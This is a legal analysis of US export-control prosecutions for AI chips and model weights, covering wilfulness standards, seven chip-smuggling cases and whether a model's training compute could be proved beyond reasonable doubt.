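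Note 2, the exclusion for less capable closed models, was more open to challenge. BIS did not say which benchmarks to use to identify the best published model, so two careful exporters could have chosen different models and reached different thresholds. They could have asked BIS to classify their weights, which counts against a claim of unfair surprise. But the right to ask would not have solved the problem if prosecutors had used a figure that BIS had given privately to another developer. In *Pulungan*, the State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 about the riflescopes' status, but the public did not learn of it until the trial. Easterbrook condemned such undisclosed rulings as secret law.

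Few defendants could have gained much from this, because the Note 2 figure was probably still too low in late 2026 to change the threshold, whichever reasonable benchmarks the exporter chose.

### Three people who send weights abroad

Suppose BIS was enforcing 4E091, and three people separately sent closed weights to a Brazilian company without a licence. No exclusion or licence exception applied.

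To convict an engineer of illegally exporting model weights, the government must prove that she knew the transfer was unlawful. Suppose she knew that training took 3 × 10^26 operations, the fact that made the weights controlled. She would still not be guilty if she had never heard of the control and thought she was making a routine delivery to a customer. The government might prove her knowledge with evidence of compliance training, a lawyer's warning or an attempt to disguise the file. In *Wu*, such evidence included an email in which Wei suggested putting a different part number on the shipping documents.

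She might also have argued for the stricter standard of *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf*. Copying a file to a customer's server looks more innocent than exporting drone technology, which weakens the comparison with *Roth*. But only a few highly skilled people have access to a leading model's weights, which counts against her argument. The stricter standard would rarely have changed the result, because an engineer who knew the transfer was unlawful would usually have known that it needed a licence.

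**A broker knew the transfer was illegal but did not know how much compute had been used to train the model.** In most circuits, he was guilty if he knew the weights needed an export licence, for example because the lab's lawyer had told him. He did not have to know about 4E091 or the 10^26-operation threshold. The Seventh Circuit's position is less certain. Under *Dobek*, knowing that the weights were on the control list should have been enough. Under *Pulungan*, he might also have had to know the amount of training compute that put them on the list.

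His reason for thinking the transfer illegal also matters. If he wrongly believed that the United States had an embargo on Brazil, he was in the same position as Pulungan, and the Seventh Circuit would have acquitted him. Other courts might have convicted him by reading *Bryan* literally, because he believed he was breaking the law. But the better view is that the belief must relate to the control he actually broke. Even in *Mousavi*, Judge Ikuta said the defendant had to know that his conduct violated the embargo on Iran.

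If training had taken only 8 × 10^25 operations, the broker could not have committed the completed offence, whatever he believed. In Lynch's example, a man who wrongly believes his unregistered shotgun is shorter than the legal minimum is innocent of possessing an unregistered firearm. The government might still have charged the broker with an attempt if somebody had told him that the count was above the threshold, since federal courts generally do not excuse an attempt that failed only because the defendant was wrong about the facts.

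Suppose an engineer calculated in good faith that training a model took 9 × 10^25 operations, but left out synthetic data. He should have added 3.1 × 10^25 for the unpublished model that generated some of the training data, for a total of 1.21 × 10^26. The export violated the EAR, and Commerce could have imposed a civil penalty. It was not a crime, because he believed that the weights needed no licence, whether he misread the technical note or did not know where the data came from. The judge in Roth's trial told jurors that acting "with a good faith belief that the conduct was lawful" is not wilful, and the Sixth Circuit approved the instruction.

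Once the engineer discovered the mistake, he would have needed authorisation to keep helping the customer use the weights, because ECRA prohibits anyone who knows of an export violation from dealing further with the illegally exported item. If the company had told Commerce that the total was 9 × 10^25 in connection with a licence or other authorisation, it would also have had to correct the figure immediately.

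### Transfers made while BIS was not enforcing the rule

The removal of 4E091 does not by itself protect someone who sent controlled weights without a licence between the compliance date of 15 May 2025 and 19 November 2026. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of beef sellers under a revoked wartime price regulation because they had allegedly broken it while it was in force and the statute behind it still applied. ECRA is also still in force. *Wu* supports the same approach because Lynch told courts to apply the regulations as they stood at the time of the export.

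Section 4819 sets no time limit for prosecutions, so the general federal limit of five years applies. Congress extended the limit to ten years for IEEPA offences in 2024, but not for ECRA offences. The government could bring charges until May 2030 for a transfer made on 15 May 2025, and until November 2031 for one made on the last day of the control. A court can pause the limit for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country.

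The government would find it much harder to prove wilfulness. Commerce had published a release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission", and GAO observed that the release described the rule's requirements in the past tense. An exporter who read it and concluded that the control had ended was wrong about the law but did not act wilfully. Pulungan made the opposite mistake. He thought a repealed embargo was still in force.

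An exporter who knew that the entry was still law is at greater risk of conviction. Suppose a lab's lawyer wrote in December 2025 that 4E091 still required a licence but that BIS would not enforce it, and the lab went ahead without one. The lab knew its conduct was unlawful, which is all that *Bryan* requires, even if it expected to escape punishment. The same applies to anyone who followed the end of the rule closely. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS filed the remote access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, so for three days an exporter could have known that the entry still applied but was about to disappear.

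The lab's best defence would be that the government had misled it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with discharging waste into a river could try to show that official regulations had misled it into believing the law did not cover such discharges. This defence, called entrapment by estoppel, normally requires that an official with the relevant authority told the defendant the conduct was legal, and that the defendant reasonably relied on that statement.

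Commerce said that BIS officials would not enforce the rule, but it never said that exporting the weights was legal. The Justice Department, which prosecutes export crimes, was not a party to the announcement. The lab could answer that GAO describes Commerce as having exclusive responsibility for investigating ECRA violations and enforcing the Act, and that the release gave companies no reason to keep applying for licences. GAO's finding that Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress should not hurt the lab, because the defence is meant to protect people who rely on officials who turn out to be wrong.

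A court applying the defence strictly would probably reject it for the lab in this example, whose own lawyer had said a licence was required. But a judge might well find it unfair to punish a company for accepting a public assurance from the agency that wrote the rule, and jurors might be reluctant to convict. Prosecution for an open commercial transfer in this period is therefore legally possible but very unlikely to succeed. BIS had promised only not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so the announcement would give much less protection to someone who lied to the government about a transfer, or who broke another part of the EAR by sending weights to a foreign military.

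## What the AI chip prosecutions have turned on

In at least seven criminal cases made public since August 2025, US prosecutors have accused 16 people and one company of illegally sending AI chips to China or conspiring to do so. Every case depends to some extent on computing power, because BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. But no defendant is publicly known to have disputed a chip's TPP or its classification. The charging papers deal mostly with where the chips were going and how the defendants hid it.

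Most of this is still allegation. Only three of the 17 defendants are known to have pleaded guilty, and none is known to have stood trial.

### The seven cases

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with violating ECRA. According to the Justice Department's summary of an affidavit filed with the complaint, they "knowingly and willfully" exported graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, through their company, ALX Solutions. The alleged exports ran from October 2022, the month BIS first controlled such chips, to July 2025.

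Three months later, prosecutors in Florida announced an indictment of Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly took 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

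Prosecutors have brought three related cases in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors then charged Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. The Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* accuses Yuan and Gong of conspiring, independently of each other, with employees of the same two companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

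In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people named Zheng, Kelly and English over servers they allegedly meant to send to China through Thailand. English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, according to the Justice Department, and 600 of them contained a chip that needed an export licence.

The largest case is in New York. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The original defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia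 bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction and concealed that many were for customers in China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, has described its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article written with AI tools from official and press reports. Shortly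 before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to investigate further.

The next table compares the cases. The codes for Hsu, Yuan and Gong come from affidavits in the Texas cases, and the others follow from the type of product.

| Defendants | Items and likely ECCN | Charges | Alleged signs of wilfulness | Latest known stage |
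|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang (California) | GPUs; 3A090 or 4A090 | Violating ECRA | Exports over almost three years through their own company | Charged, August 2025 |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Florida) | A100, H100 and H200; 3A090.a or 4A090.a | ECRA violations and conspiracy; smuggling; money laundering | Knew licences were required; false paperwork; front company | Indicted, November 2025 |
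| Hsu and Hao Global (Texas) | H100 and H200; 4A090.a | Smuggling; unlawful export activities | False shipping records | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Yuan (Texas) | A100, H100 and H200 products; 3A090.a, 4A090.a and 5A002.z | Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Discussed giving officials false information | Charged, November 2025 |
| Gong (Texas) | As for Yuan | Smuggling; conspiracy | Hired workers to disguise the goods | Charged, December 2025 |
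| Zheng, Kelly and English | 600 servers with a controlled chip; probably 4A090 | Conspiracy to smuggle | Named Thai companies as the buyers | Charged, March 2026 |
| Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao (New York) | Servers with B200, H100 or H200 chips; 4A090.a or a related entry | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | False records; decoys for inspections; messages about the real buyer | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

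### How prosecutors plead classification

The Texas complaints deal with the performance limits most directly. The BIS agent Tyler Fox swore the affidavit against Yuan. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, first recites the TPP and performance-density limits in 3A090.a. He then assigns each product a code:

- **4A090.a:** H100 and H200 GPUs, H200 baseboards (boards that hold several GPUs), and A100 boards.
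- **3A090.a:** an A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.
- **5A002.z:** Supermicro servers fitted with A100 baseboards.

For each group, Fox cites the reasons for control and the regulation that requires a licence for China. In these paragraphs, he does not give any product's TPP or any calculation that links the products to the limits. The affidavit against Gong, sworn by another BIS agent, contains nearly identical paragraphs (O'Neill, *Criminal Complaint*, 2025).

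That is enough for a complaint, which only has to show probable cause. Under *Wu*, the government would have to prove the classification to a jury at trial. It could do so with Nvidia's published specifications and a witness to explain the arithmetic.

Both affidavits seem to misdate the limits. Fox and O'Neill set out the TPP and density limits while describing the controls that began in October 2022, before turning to the October 2023 rule. But the 2022 test was different, and BIS didn't introduce the density limit until a year later. The mistake should not affect either case, because the A100 and H100 met both versions of the test, and the later version had applied since 17 November 2023, before Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy in May 2025.

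The date would matter for chips such as the H800, which Nvidia designed to fall outside the 2022 test. Exporting one to China without a licence was ordinarily legal on 16 November 2023 and illegal the next day. The servers in the case against Zheng, Kelly and English were ordered in October 2023, so prosecutors will need to establish which chips the servers contained and when the defendants planned to export them.

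The choice of codes is also slightly inconsistent. Fox puts an A100 GPU under the entry for chips and the H100 GPU under the entry for computers, boards and components, without explaining the difference. The servers have a third code because 5A002 covers equipment with encryption. BIS added the .z paragraph to that entry for equipment that also meets the limits for AI chips or computers. A defence lawyer could ask about these choices, but all three codes depend on the same performance limits, and all three required a licence for China.

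The public descriptions of the classification are shorter in the other cases. Florida prosecutors refer simply to "controlled" GPUs. According to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the New York indictment names the B200, H100 and H200, and servers containing them, as items on the Commerce Control List.

### Why a dispute over TPP would rarely help

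Most of these chips are far above the limit. The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP at which 3A090.a covers a chip, so the defence could not bring them under the limit by disputing a measurement or a rounding rule.

The A100 is much closer to the limits. Its TPP is 4 percent over the limit of 4,800, and its density is about 2 percent over the limit of 5.92 in the alternative test. If a defence expert persuaded the jury that the true TPP was 4,700, the density would be 5.7 and the chip would fall outside both tests in 3A090.a.

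The chip would still fall under 3A090.b, which also requires a licence for China. The exporter might have qualified for a licence exception, but only after notifying BIS. A defendant who had not done so would gain little from winning the argument, though they could perhaps object that the indictment cited the wrong paragraph.

The number of chips makes no difference to classification either. Prosecutors do not have to add up computing power to prove any of these cases. In the Florida case, one unlicensed A100 would have been enough for a violation. The 400 A100s involved have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of the 12 million at which BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres begins to apply.

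In the case against Zheng, Kelly and English, 150 of the 750 servers ordered did not contain the controlled chip. One buyer ordered all 750 from one supplier, allegedly for the same final destination. Whether a server needed a licence because of its computing power depended on what was inside it, but the alleged lie about the Thai buyers covered the whole order.

Defendants could also point out that BIS relaxed its licensing policy on H200s for China in January 2026. A jury might wonder how dangerous the exports were if officials now approve similar ones. But the change came after most of the alleged exports, and it kept the licence requirement. According to the indictment, none of the Florida defendants, for example, ever applied for a licence.

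### Evidence of wilfulness

Prosecutors have mainly cited the defendants' alleged secrecy as evidence that they knew they were breaking the law. Prosecutors have not needed to show that anyone calculated a TPP or read the entry for AI chips.

The Florida indictment makes the most direct allegation, that the defendants knew they needed licences. As evidence, prosecutors cite fake contracts, false paperwork and lies about the destination. Two of the defendants controlled the company that bought the chips, Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. An odd company name proves little by itself, since businesses change direction, but it is stronger evidence if the owners also lied about where the goods were going.

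The strongest allegation against Yuan concerns what happened after BIS detained a shipment. Fox says Yuan and others discussed giving officials false information about the final customer to get the chips back. Yuan also allegedly agreed that employees sent to inspect the chips would not mention China. If the government proves those conversations took place, it will be hard for him to argue that he thought the export was lawful.

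Another allegation against Yuan is less clear. When somebody told an employee to put false labels on a different batch of GPUs, Yuan allegedly said not to, because the labels could cause problems. Prosecutors can argue that he was worried about attracting attention, while his lawyers can argue that he refused to take part in a deception. According to Fox, the employee thought Yuan feared the labels would look suspicious, but that is one witness's account of another person's reasons.

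The evidence of Gong's knowledge is more indirect. One of the workers he allegedly hired to relabel boxes told agents that he suspected "it was not a good thing". The worker had seen videos explaining that such products could not go to China, so he had some idea that the exports were illegal without knowing any classification code. But this shows only what the worker thought, and he said Gong never explained why the boxes needed new labels. Prosecutors would have to infer Gong's knowledge from his role in organising and paying for the work.

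In New York, prosecutors rely on false records, encrypted messages and non-working copies of servers set out for inspections. Much of the alleged deception was aimed at Supermicro's own compliance staff, who had to approve the sales. This suggests that the defendants knew the staff would object to the truth, though the objections could have been commercial as well as legal. The allegation that some copies were also prepared for a Commerce Department inspection is stronger evidence that the defendants were worried about export law.

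The December indictment adds messages between Liaw and Shao. According to Inquisitr, Supermicro suspended dealings with Megaspeed for compliance reasons around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked him to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

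If those messages are authentic and complete, they are good evidence that Liaw knew about the hidden buyer. Prosecutors will need other evidence that he knew the servers would go to China, because Megaspeed is in Singapore. Liaw also sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 newspaper headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. The screenshot is weaker evidence of what he knew at the time of earlier orders, because he could have first learned of such purchases from the article.

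Prosecutors also stress who the customers were. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. That may affect how a judge or jury sees the harm, but the servers were controlled regardless, because they needed a licence for any buyer in China. The Justice Department's announcement called them "Super Intelligence Technology", a phrase that does not appear in the export entries.

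### Smuggling, fraud and conspiracy

Prosecutors have charged ECRA offences in four of the seven cases. Hsu and Gong faced smuggling charges instead, and prosecutors also framed the case against Zheng, Kelly and English as a smuggling conspiracy. Only the California and Florida defendants are known to face charges of violating ECRA, with or without a charge of conspiring to violate it.

The federal smuggling statute punishes anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods contrary to any US law or regulation. If that law is the licence requirement, the government must still prove that the chips needed a licence. But exporters must also file accurate electronic information about every shipment worth $2,500 or more. In the Texas cases, the shipping papers allegedly described GPUs as adapters or other ordinary parts. A prosecutor could base a smuggling charge on such a false filing, regardless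 of the chip's TPP.

Smuggling carries up to ten years in prison, half the maximum for an ECRA offence, but charging it may let the government avoid both the classification question and an argument over wilfulness. O'Neill nevertheless included the export codes in his affidavit against Gong, which leaves prosecutors free to rely on either kind of violation.

The item itself also matters less when the charge is conspiracy, because the crime is the agreement. Federal courts generally do not accept the defense that the plan could not have worked. BIS had already detained the chips when Yuan allegedly helped arrange their inspection, so nobody could have exported that shipment. If some chips turned out to be uncontrolled, people who had agreed to export controlled ones could still be guilty.

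The New York defendants are also charged with conspiring to defraud the United States. This charge covers agreements to obstruct a government function by deceit, such as misleading officials who inspect exported goods, even if the government lost no money. Prosecutors would not have to prove a completed unlicensed export, but they would still want to show that the servers were controlled, because the inspections and the alleged motive make little sense otherwise.

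Money laundering is prominent in the Florida case. Counting each defendant's charges separately, the indictment contains:

| Type of charge | Ho | Raymond | Li | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA violations and conspiracy | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Smuggling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Money laundering and conspiracy | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 38 |

More than half of the charges therefore concern payments. Prosecutors say the defendants received over $3.89 million from China to fund the exports. If the exports needed no licence and involved no false filings, the money-laundering charges would probably fail too, because sending money for a lawful purchase of chips is not laundering.

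False statements appear throughout the seven cases, but mostly as evidence for other charges. The exception may be Hsu's case, where "unlawful export activities" probably refers to the offence of filing false export information, which Fox and O'Neill call by a similar name in their affidavits.

### Pleas and open questions

The three known guilty pleas come from two of the cases. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty before prosecutors announced the charges against Yuan and Gong. In the affidavits against those two, agents describe an unnamed Houston resident and his company, apparently Hsu and Hao Global, who bought at least $60 million of GPUs from one American supplier. The resident and his company allegedly received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics company at the centre of the other cases.

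Sun pleaded guilty in New York on 8 October 2026. He admitted the three conspiracies charged in the March indictment and a fourth charge related to obstruction of justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

Guilty pleas do not resolve the classification question, because a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the chance to make the government prove its case, and the court does not have to decide an argument that nobody raises. Sun's plea is also not proof against Liaw, although Sun could testify about what they said to each other. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) suggests that Sun may become a cooperating witness.

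Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Patel writes that the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded records from Supermicro. The trial may be the first in this group to test the government's evidence. Liaw could contest the classification, but he seems more likely to argue about what he knew. The servers' specifications are public, and a co-founder of the company that builds them would have difficulty claiming he didn't know how they performed.

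TPP could still become a serious issue, despite the lack of disputes so far. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and they have chosen cases that involve well-known products and alleged lies to officials or business partners. None of the known cases is about a company that miscalculated the TPP of a new chip just above a limit and exported it openly. The government might treat such a mistake as a civil matter, or the company might report it and settle. The criminal cases are therefore good evidence that prosecutors can enforce the chip controls without a dispute over the TPP calculation when the chip is famous and the defendants hid what they were doing, but they are weak evidence about harder classifications.

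### Cadence and the identity of the customer

Export liability does not always depend on performance. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It also agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021 its Chinese operation supplied design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, partly through orders placed under another name.

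BIS had put the university on its Entity List in 2015 for using American parts to build supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. The listing required a licence for everything subject to the EAR, so prosecutors had to show who the customer was and that people at Cadence knew enough to make the company criminally responsible, but not that the tools exceeded a technical limit.

The evidence in the Cadence case resembles that in the chip prosecutions, because employees allegedly hid the real customer behind a different name. The main difference is that Cadence might not have needed a licence to sell the same tools to an unlisted Chinese university, while Ho and his co-defendants would have needed one to send A100s to any university in China.

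Cadence also had reasons to settle that an individual broker does not. A company cannot go to prison, but a long case could threaten its ability to export and its relations with the government. Cadence's plea is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would have judged the case.

### Linwei Ding and trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI data centres, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He was also involved with technology companies in China. Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, but did not charge him under ECRA. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

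To prove theft of a trade secret, the government must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the secrecy gave it economic value. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one. The performance of Google's chips might help show that the files were valuable, but the crime did not require any particular TPP. The natural defence is to dispute the secrecy, for example by arguing that many employees could open the files.

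Ding's case also differs because the crime can be complete without any files leaving the United States. An employee can steal a trade secret by copying it without permission, whereas an export offence requires a transfer abroad, or an attempt or agreement to make one. Prosecutors in a trade-secret case therefore do not need to find a foreign server or prove that a licence was required.

Trade-secret law protects the owner of information, so it does not stop an owner from sending its own technology to a foreign customer. Google could have given the same files to a Chinese company without committing theft, and only export controls or another national security law could have prevented it. Trade-secret charges could apply to an employee who stole unpublished model weights, whatever the training compute, but not to a developer who sold its own.

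No ECRA prosecution over model weights is publicly known. A prosecution under 4E091 would conflict with BIS's November 2026 statement that the government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

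## Whether a charge based on training compute could be proved

The chip prosecutions suggest an argument for making criminal liability depend on the computation used to train a model:

1. The chip controls use a computing number to define which chips need a licence.
2. Courts convict people who export those chips without one.
3. Weights classified by training compute resemble chips classified by performance in the ways that matter to a criminal case.
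4. Criminal liability for exporting weights above a training-compute threshold is therefore workable.

Entry 3A090 controls chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The only known convictions in the chip cases rest on guilty pleas, and no defendant has publicly disputed a chip's performance. These cases are good evidence that a computing figure causes little trouble when both sides accept it, but they don't show what happens when the defence contests it, which is much more likely with model weights.

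### Chips and weights as evidence

TPP is the same for every chip of a given model, no matter who owned it before. An agent who seizes a box of H100s can read the product name and work out the TPP from Nvidia's data sheet. If the defendant disputes the data sheet, a laboratory can test the chip. BIS already requires laboratory testing before H200-class chips go to China.

Nobody can read the number of training operations from a model's weights. An investigator who seizes a weights file can count the parameters, which gives *N* in the formula 6*ND* but not *D*, the number of training tokens. A file with 400 billion parameters would be the same size whether the developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, for 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or on 45 trillion, for 1.08 × 10^26. Test scores would give a clue, because more training usually improves them, but Epoch AI's estimates from scores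 were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A defendant could also argue that the model scored well because its developer was efficient.

| | Chip under 3A090 | Weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Peak speed of the design | Work done during training |
| Can it change? | Only if the maker changes the product | It rises with further training |
| Public source | Manufacturer's data sheet | Usually none |
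| Test of the seized item | Gives the number directly | Gives a rough estimate at best |
| Who has the evidence | The manufacturer or any competent laboratory | The developer and perhaps its cloud provider |

Because the compute count rises during training, prosecutors also have to connect the exported file to a particular point in the run. Developers save copies of the weights as they go. If one of those copies matches the seized file exactly, prosecutors can use the logs to show how much training came before it. If the seized weights were trained further after being copied, there may be no matching copy.

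Someone who buys or steals model weights may never learn how much compute was used to train them, whereas a buyer of chips can look up their TPP. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Because some companies cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines also give substitute thresholds.

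In most US appeals courts, a thief who knew the transfer was illegal could be guilty without knowing how much compute was used to train the model. His ignorance would still make the case harder to prove, because prosecutors could not use his messages or admissions to establish the amount and would need evidence from the developer.

Criminal cases often depend on an object's past. A stolen watch looks like any other watch, and in many federal gun cases prosecutors must prove that the gun once crossed a state line. They usually do this by showing that it was made in another state. One witness can often establish yes-or-no facts like these. Training compute is harder to prove because it is a sum over many stages of training. If the total is near 10^26 operations, a modest error in the figure for one stage could change whether it exceeds the threshold.

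### Four kinds of evidence for a count

Training logs are the best evidence because they record how many tokens the developer processed at each stage and which version of the model resulted. Developers have commercial reasons to keep them. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 would cost about $70 million, and few companies would spend that much without tracking it.

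The logs do not have to be perfect. Erben and colleagues note that something fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of a log for every chip. While Meta was training Llama 3, failures occurred every three hours but reduced efficiency by only about 1 percent.

**A compute budget** is good evidence of what executives expected, but it does not prove what happened. BIS observed that developers decide at the outset how many operations to use. Erben and colleagues think a developer can estimate the total with high confidence in the last two weeks before training starts, once it has committed the chips and settled the design. However, if a developer budgets 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stops after 85 percent of the run, the total is 9.4 × 10^25. Later fine-tuning may not be in the budget at all.

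An expert can calculate the total from the **number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*)**, using 6*ND* or a fuller formula. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap is small partly because Meta used very long texts for only about 5 percent of the training.

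Erben and colleagues warn that any such figure is "only an approximation", because software settings and the chips' own instructions affect how many operations the chips perform. This matters less for 4E091 because BIS told exporters to count the operations that training required regardless of hardware limitations. An expert with complete records could therefore calculate the total quite precisely. Disputes about which steps the technical notes included would be harder to resolve.

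**Chip-hours** give a figure when the design or the data are secret:

**operations = number of chips × peak rate × time × utilisation**

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a developer uses 32,000 of them for 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At full speed they would perform 2.46 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on utilisation, or how close to full speed the chips run:

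| Utilisation | Operations | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.49 × 10^26 | No |
| 30 percent | 0.74 × 10^26 | No |
| 35 percent | 0.86 × 10^26 | No |
| 45 percent | 1.11 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 50 percent | 1.23 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60 percent | 1.48 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run reaches the threshold at about 41 percent utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the methods behind its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent for language models. Both ranges extend above and below 41 percent, so a bill for 69 million chip-hours could not prove the charge by itself. A bill for a much larger run might, because 100,000 H100s used for the same 90 days would perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations even at 20 percent utilization.

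Prosecutors could narrow the range by finding the utilisation the developer measured. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token requires, so multiplying it by the chip-hours gives the same total as calculating from the parameters and data. Agreement between the two figures would therefore not be independent confirmation. An expert could instead take the utilisation from similar runs, which would be independent but less precise.

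Chip-hours can also include work that 4E091 did not count, such as running a model that filters training data. Erben and colleagues note that the method cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chip. If the records omit the number format, they suggest assuming the shortest one, although this may overstate the total. That suits a regulator that wants to catch every risky model, but a criminal court has to resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour. In the example, assuming 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones doubles the peak rate. At 35 percent utilisation, this assumption alone raises the total from 0.86 × 10^26 to 1.72 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

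Cloud companies have billing and performance records for their customers. According to Erben and colleagues, these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the capacity for other things. An upper limit below 10^26 operations could clear a defendant, but a higher limit would not be enough to prove the charge. A developer can also split a run among several cloud companies, so each has records of only part of it.

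Electricity records have a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the chips' power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. For 32,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that is 44 megawatts, or about 95 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A bill of roughly that size would support testimony about how many chips ran and for how long, but it would not reliably distinguish 35 percent utilisation from 45 percent.

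### Error margins and reasonable doubt

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence ratings, and each rating stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is rated "Speculative" because it comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

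European regulators also accept some error. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on training compute. Developers may estimate compute from chip use or from the model's design, but the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the same figure and adds that developers must keep records of their method.

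If an estimate could be wrong by these amounts, it would have to be well above 10^26 before the whole range was over the threshold:

| Source of the margin | Size | Lowest estimate with its whole range at or above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 30 percent | 1.43 × 10^26 |
| Largest usual gap between chip-hours and 6*ND*, from Erben and colleagues | Factor of 2 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 |
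| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 | 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

A criminal jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally decline to express as a percentage. Even a "Confident" estimate of 3 × 10^26 leaves about a 5 percent chance that the true count is below the threshold, if errors are equally likely in both directions. Some jurors might convict on that evidence and others might not. They would not have to agree on whether the count was 3 × 10^26 or 4 × 10^26, since both exceed the threshold.

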